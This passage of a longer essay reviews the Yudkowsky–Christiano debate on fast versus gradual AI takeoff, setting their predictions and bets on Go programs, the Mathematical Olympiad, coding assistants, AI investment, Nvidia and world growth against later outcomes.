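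Byrnes answered that a weaker version might exist but would attract little attention unless it did something language models could not already do. He thought that by the time it was impressive, the work would be almost finished. He also doubted that adding imitation would help, since a person who reflexively repeated what others said would probably learn less.

Another commenter argued from evolution. Natural selection works by small steps, so each innovation in the brain must have been useful when it appeared, and an AI with only some of them should be useful too. A third reader replied that engineers copying a finished design need not follow the order in which it developed. Inventors improved the steam engine step by step, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place. This reply is a good answer to the argument from evolution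 and the best defence of the missing-piece analogy in the exchange. However, it applies only if researchers copy the brain that way, and companies would still have a strong reason to look for an order in which the partial copies are useful.

The readers also disputed Byrnes's computing figures. One estimated that training with as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 five years later. The lower cost would make it easier for a small group to stumble on a new method. Another pointed out that storing one byte for each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections would take about 3,000 times the memory of a large gaming card.

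Byrnes returned to the question of small steps in February 2026, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He started from three estimates that the computation needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. He called it somewhat misleading to attribute this trend, as people often do, to a long tail of small improvements that add up over the years. He argued that where this explanation is true, it is because language models depend on huge amounts of data and computation, and that a brain-like AI would not share this dependence.

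The first half of his claim has some support. Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. The innovations they tested at small scale accounted for less than a factor of 10, and others they found in the literature for less than another 10. Together, these make up under half of the gain on a logarithmic scale (log 100 / log 22,000 is 46 percent). Much of the rest seems to come from methods that, like the Transformer, help more as training runs get bigger. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the importance of such methods as weak evidence that past algorithmic progress is a poor guide to future progress, and says they could feature in a plausible argument either for or against runaway software progress.

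## Go programs, coding assistants and the bets that followed

Forecasts based on AI's own history don't depend on whether minds are like bombs or aeroplanes. Christiano had written in 2018 that past AI applications seemed to be the closest analogies to AGI. Yudkowsky used the same history to argue against smooth progress. In September 2021 he said that AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 had each surprised people who believed in smooth progress, and that 2015 to 2020 had been even less smooth than he had expected. Christiano thought that forecasts based on Yudkowsky's views would have been more wrong than right over those years. Neither had published enough forecasts beforehand to prove his case, so they argued about how large the past surprises had been and then tried to bet on future ones.

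### How far Go programs jumped ahead

AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in March 2016. In a September 2021 discussion, Christiano and colleagues tried to work out how far AlphaGo departed from the trend in Go programs. Christiano first counted in stones, the unit used for handicaps. Programs had gained about one stone a year since 1980, and by 2012 the best played like strong amateurs. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan was 4 or 5 stones better, close to the trend. A later version gained about 8 more. (Christiano called it AlphaZero, but the paper he linked describes AlphaGo Zero.) He attributed about 3 stones of the excess to extra computing power and concluded that the program was five or six years ahead of the trend.

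Yudkowsky distrusted measuring Go strength in stones. He suspected that someone had picked this measure in hindsight because it made the result seem predictable, and he thought Elo ratings were the obvious choice. Christiano replied that his Go graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo, and then redid the calculation in Elo points, where a player with a 200-point lead wins about 76 percent of games.

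1. The new program was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012.
2. At roughly 200 points a year, that is 16 years of progress.
3. Only about 5 years had passed, so the program was 11 years ahead.

He subtracted at least two years for the faster hardware the program used in play, and more because a program's rating tends to be inflated when it plays against versions of itself. That left seven to nine years, but he later added a note giving about 10 as his best guess. The estimate depends on how fast programs had been improving before. He had also equated one stone with 230 points, and if programs had gained a stone a year, the lead before corrections would be 9 years instead of 11. A moderate discontinuity starts at 10 years on AI Impacts' scale, so Go is right at the boundary.

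Yudkowsky recalled that he was most shocked to learn that the first version of AlphaGo had beaten a professional, and less shocked by AlphaGo Zero. On Christiano's figures, though, the first version was close to the trend and AlphaGo Zero was far from it, so surprise is poor evidence of a discontinuity.

Christiano argued that the jump happened because hardly anyone had spent money on better Go programs, so individual programmers wrote the best ones until a large laboratory took an interest. He expected such jumps in neglected areas but not in AGI, which would have to compete with an industry that had invested trillions of dollars.

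The first of Yudkowsky's two objections was that nobody had forecast AlphaGo's win. He did not recall AI researchers announcing, a year before AlphaGo, that they were about to beat professionals. Expert forecasters had given the program a 20 percent chance against Lee, and Yudkowsky had not disagreed. He asked whether Christiano had predicted the win because it was on trend, and Christiano had no such forecast ready.

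The second objection was that whether a field counts as neglected depends on where one draws its boundary. Companies were already spending billions on better software when about 15 people with Google's computers built AlphaGo, so somebody could have argued in 2014 that software was too crowded a field for a jump. Yudkowsky thought AGI could likewise come from a prototype slightly outside the area where most AI money was going. Christiano's explanation fits Go well, but it can rule out a jump in AGI only if heavy investment covers the particular method that works.

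### AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2 is harder for gradualists to explain because researchers had worked on protein structure for decades. Every two years they hold a contest to predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. By DeepMind's figures, the winner's median score on the hardest targets rose from about 40 out of 100 in 2016 to nearly 60 in 2018, when the first AlphaFold won, and to 87 in 2020 with AlphaFold 2.

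AlphaFold 2 had a weaker predecessor two years earlier, as Christiano's basic argument requires. Yudkowsky argued that the first AlphaFold was not accurate enough to replace other ways of finding a protein's shape, but that AlphaFold 2 was. He added that neither had changed much outside science.

When Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed AlphaFold 2, Christiano said he did not know what it was good for and guessed that its value was "pretty small". His guess now looks too low, at least for science. Two of the program's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and more than two million people had used it by then, according to the prize announcement. Its commercial value is still hard to separate from that of the drugs and materials it may contribute to.

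### Why they agreed on so few bets

Christiano offered to bet on almost anything, including test scores, wages, the size of industries and the income from coding assistants. Yudkowsky found the offer hard to accept because his view was about the end of the process and implied little about the years before it. He summed it up as "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply". Like Christiano, he would forecast the next few years by extending current trends.

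Yudkowsky expected some trends to break upward but could not say which. For example, he would not have picked Go in 2015. He therefore wanted to bet on a portfolio of trends, and Cotra suggested six benchmarks. Christiano was willing to accept any method of counting upward breaks, but they never settled on one. A bet on world economic growth had a different problem, since Yudkowsky could collect only when the world was about to end.

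Yudkowsky did make one general prediction, that the time AI takes to go from first managing a narrow task to beating the best humans at it would keep shrinking, as it had from chess to Go. Christiano also expected these intervals to last years instead of decades, so the prediction did not distinguish their views. He suggested estimating one case, how long AI would take to go from the level of an average high-school student to that of a medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students.

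### The Olympiad bet

In comments under the first published transcript, Christiano raised his odds of an AI gold medal over a few days in November 2021. He first said it was more than five years away and gave about 1 percent for 2024, then gave just under 4 percent by the end of 2025. After looking up old problems and medal thresholds, he raised this to 8 percent, partly because solving four of the six problems is sometimes enough for gold. Yudkowsky said at least 16 percent. Forecasters on Metaculus were at about 8 percent, with a median date of 2039.

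In early 2022, Christiano set out the terms of the bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. For Yudkowsky to win, an AI built before the contest had to win gold under its time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. No money was at stake. If an AI succeeded, Yudkowsky would gain one "bit" of credibility, because he had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had (16 against 8 percent). An observer who had trusted both men equally should then trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. If no AI succeeded, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92 percent and Yudkowsky had given it 84.

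Christiano also gave a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those contests. He defined the hardest problem as usually problem 6, with exceptions for types of problem that are easy for machines.

In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-level results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that only Google had officially entered, and that the Olympiad certified its result. OpenAI tested its own model on the same problems. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes the Olympiad's president confirming Google's score of 35 out of 42. Christiano accepted that Yudkowsky had won their bet.

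The result surprised some of the people who produced it. *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* reproduces the announcement by OpenAI's Alexander Wei, who had forecast in 2021 that AI would score 30 percent on MATH, a much easier test, by July 2025. Wei also described the progress as a fairly regular series, in which the problems AI could solve went from those that take a top human about 0.1 minutes to those that take 1, then 10, then 100. A gradualist could draw a straight line through those points, although nobody had used that line to forecast the gold medal.

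Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the medal owed much to that year's problems. On a difficulty scale kept by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, five of the six problems scored 25 or less, which had happened only once before since 2000. The sixth scored 50, and no system even found its answer. In May, Google's model had already solved a problem rated 30. Epoch AI thought the main advance was in reliability, since each model had one submission and its five proofs had no gaps. AI has since gone well beyond school contests to proving open conjectures, so the failure on problem 6 did not mark a lasting plateau.

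Christiano's forecast for the hardest problem narrowly held. In 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof solved problem 6, which only five human contestants had solved. But under one of his exceptions, problem 3 counted as the hardest that year because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. No AI solved problem 3. AlphaProof also took up to three days on some problems, far longer than the contest allows.

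The bet is weaker evidence about takeoff speed than its fame suggests. Christiano wrote in advance that it was mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Few people had worked on automated proof, so his theory allowed a jump there and he had almost no trend to extrapolate. Still, he said that if an AI won a gold medal, he might raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30 to 50 percent, or to somewhat less than 50 if AI could not solve the hardest problems.

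Christiano reached his odds by extending the results of an early theorem-proving system and allowing for more money, without using an analogy. Yudkowsky used an analogy from AI itself, rather than from the atomic bomb, the Wright brothers or chimpanzees. He suspected that theorem proving was still missing its equivalent of the search method that had made AlphaGo possible. AlphaProof, which DeepMind based on AlphaZero, fits this analogy well, but it reached only silver. Language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary prose reached gold. Several commenters on the bet who had no stake in the takeoff debate gave higher odds than either man.

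### Coding assistants

In August 2021 OpenAI released a new version of Codex, a program that writes computer code from instructions in English. Christiano thought it was a much better demonstration than anything before it but still not useful. He expected coding assistants to improve in small steps until they made programming much faster, and suggested that their revenue might start below $10 million a year and double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it made a massive leap within two and programmers adopted it everywhere. He said he might have bet on "literally anything else" against Christiano's particular curve.

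Christiano was right that the assistants would keep improving and would matter well before AGI, but his revenue curve was far too low. If sales had started at $10 million in 2022, when GitHub began selling an assistant built on Codex, doubling every year would have brought them to $80 million in 2025. In December 2025 Anthropic announced that a single product, its coding agent Claude Code, had reached annualized revenue of $1 billion within six months of general release.

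This is a win for Yudkowsky's side of the bet he tentatively offered, but a weak one, because his side covered every other outcome. He had also said that if he bet on a jump in income, it would be in a lightly regulated business such as Codex, and he was right about that. He had proposed that Christiano should win if income followed a smooth exponential and that he himself should win if it looked "jumpier". The result of that test is ambiguous. Anthropic said in February 2026 that its total revenue had grown more than tenfold in each of the previous three years, which is steady growth, but at a rate neither man had predicted.

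The effect on programmers is clearer. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions, according to Infobae's article that month, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. This figure measures the volume of code, not its value, so it does not mean research was moving 45 times as fast.

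Christiano also expected AI to take over AI research gradually, whereas Yudkowsky said AI doing all of it sounded like something that would happen after the end of the world. Anthropic published an estimate in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. This supports Christiano's claim that partial automation comes first. But six months is a very short time for a change of that size, and his definition of a slow takeoff requires the world economy to respond over four years.

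One of his specific forecasts now looks wrong. He predicted that AI would not be able to carry out the machine learning experiments of 2020 without human input before world output had doubled within a four-year period. Experiments of that kind are now well within the reach of coding agents, and world output has not come close to doubling that fast.

### Investment and Nvidia's profits

Christiano guessed in 2021 that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research, and expected investment to reach trillions before AGI. He estimated that the whole project, including chips and data centres, would cost around $10 trillion. Yudkowsky called investment and revenue on that scale "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. He said that if spending on a particular AGI project passed $50 billion, an observer should start to suspect that the world was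 more like Christiano's. He thought spending of $10 trillion would be perhaps 20 times as likely on Christiano's view as on his own.

Spending has moved strongly in Christiano's direction. Alphabet, Google's parent, reported capital spending of $24.6 billion in 2021 and $91.4 billion in 2025, mostly on computers and data centres. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent roughly $400 billion in 2025. In January of that year, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in data centres over four years. This is ten times Yudkowsky's threshold, but it was a statement of intent, and the data centres would serve many models. In November 2026, the International Energy Agency forecast $4 trillion of investment related to data centres by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's report on its World Energy Outlook.

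Christiano had compared AI to semiconductors and other large industries, in which heavy investment comes before the biggest results. Yudkowsky's comparison with the Wright Flyer and the first reactor suggested that the decisive work might happen away from the main spending. He allowed that AGI might lie in the middle of the gold rush, but thought this sounded less like the history he knew. So far the most capable systems have come from the companies spending the most, on the kind of model that attracted the money.

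Christiano applied the same reasoning about competition to Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, and was badly wrong. He believed Nvidia was selling its chips at about ten times their cost and that rivals would reduce this markup. He also expected its shares to do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI, and suggested comparing it with TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that manufactures its chips. He said he had already lost a similar bet over the previous year.

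Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, was 65 percent in the year to January 2022, 75 percent in the year to January 2025 and 71 percent in the year after, according to its annual reports. At 65 percent, Nvidia was selling its products for 2.9 times their direct cost, and at 75 percent for 4 times. These figures cover the whole company, so they do not show the markup on AI chips alone, but the markup clearly did not collapse. By the end of 2024, Nvidia's share price was about six times what it had been when the two men talked, while TSMC's had less than doubled.

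Yudkowsky made no forecast of his own and so earned no credit, as Christiano pointed out at the time. The missed forecast still weakens Christiano's case, because he expects smooth progress on the grounds that large profits quickly attract competitors. Here the profits were enormous and public, yet rivals had not competed them away after more than four years.

### World growth

Yudkowsky expected world output to stay on its trend until the end. He thought there might be a brief period of "strange half-genius systems", but that they would still not be allowed to build houses. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow 10 percent in a single year before any catastrophe. They agreed that a year of recovery from a pandemic should not count.

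It has not happened yet. The International Monetary Fund puts world growth at between 3 and 4 percent in each year from 2023 to 2025. Yudkowsky's forecast has therefore been right so far, but almost any economist would have made the same one.

Christiano's forecast was not due by now either, because AI companies are still small compared with the world economy. OpenAI's finance chief said its annualized revenue was $2 billion in 2023 and more than $20 billion in 2025, about 0.02 percent of world output. If the company kept growing at that pace, more than threefold a year, its revenue would reach 1 percent of today's world output in about three and a half years. Revenue is a crude measure of value added, and no company grows that fast indefinitely, but the calculation shows that AI can grow explosively for years before the growth appears in world output.

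In 2021, Christiano described signs that would make him think he was in Yudkowsky's world. One was low overall growth of AI, which has not happened. Another was AI that looked very smart but added little value. That is harder to judge, because customers' spending on AI is growing rapidly but its effect on world output is still too small to see.

### Sudden gains on benchmarks

Cotra suggested that strong upward breaks on benchmarks should count in Yudkowsky's favour. Her example was an AI that had learned how to learn video games and could master a new one within a few hours of play. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, comes close to that test. It puts an AI in unfamiliar game-like environments and leaves it to work out the rules. At launch, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra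 scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

Going from under 1 percent to 70 percent in eight months is abrupt, as Yudkowsky's prediction of shrinking intervals would suggest, but it may not reflect a discontinuity in the underlying ability. Christiano had said in 2021 that scores on hard problems would stay flat for a while and then rise, so one should measure performance across a range of difficulties. If a test's tasks are similarly difficult, models can go from failing almost all of them to passing most while their ability improves steadily. The designers also chose tasks that current models failed, so the starting score was bound to be low.

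Christiano's sign of a real break was a large departure from the usual relation between a model's size and its performance. Outsiders can no longer check for this because the leading companies do not publish the sizes of their models. Cotra's example also specified small models, but the systems that now do well on ARC-AGI-3 are among the most powerful ever built.

They also disagreed about how language models would improve. Christiano thought that more layers, perhaps with a change in the training objective, would be enough to get from GPT-3 to something like a rather dull person. Yudkowsky expected that to require at least one big change of architecture. From 2024 onwards, companies made large gains by using trial and error to train models to reason before answering. That looks like Christiano's change of objective, and published designs still rely on the Transformer architecture.

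But the test was never precise. When Christiano named possible innovations, Yudkowsky classed several as large, including some that researchers had already tried. Christiano concluded that big changes were already happening more than once a year. Yudkowsky replied that it is easy to find a big change to try and much harder to find one that works.

### Forecasts still open

Most of what the two men cared about has not been tested. World output has not doubled over any four-year or one-year period, and no AI has improved itself from far below human ability to far above it in hours or days.

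Christiano thought that no AI would pass a rigorous Turing test before the four-year doubling. He meant a test in which a clever judge tries to tell the machine from a person and can learn from several attempts. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, found that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time, but their conversations lasted only five minutes. If an AI passed the rigorous test while the economy grew at its usual rate, that would count against Christiano. It would not help Yudkowsky much, since he also expected that no AI would pass that test until the end.

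Christiano expected fully automated factories, followed by heavy automation of factory construction, before the most extreme changes. Yudkowsky thought factories that build factories would come after the end of the world as we know it. He said that if Tesla were gearing up to build a factory that could copy itself completely, including its mining, chips and solar panels, "we're clearly in the Paulverse", meaning the world Christiano expected.
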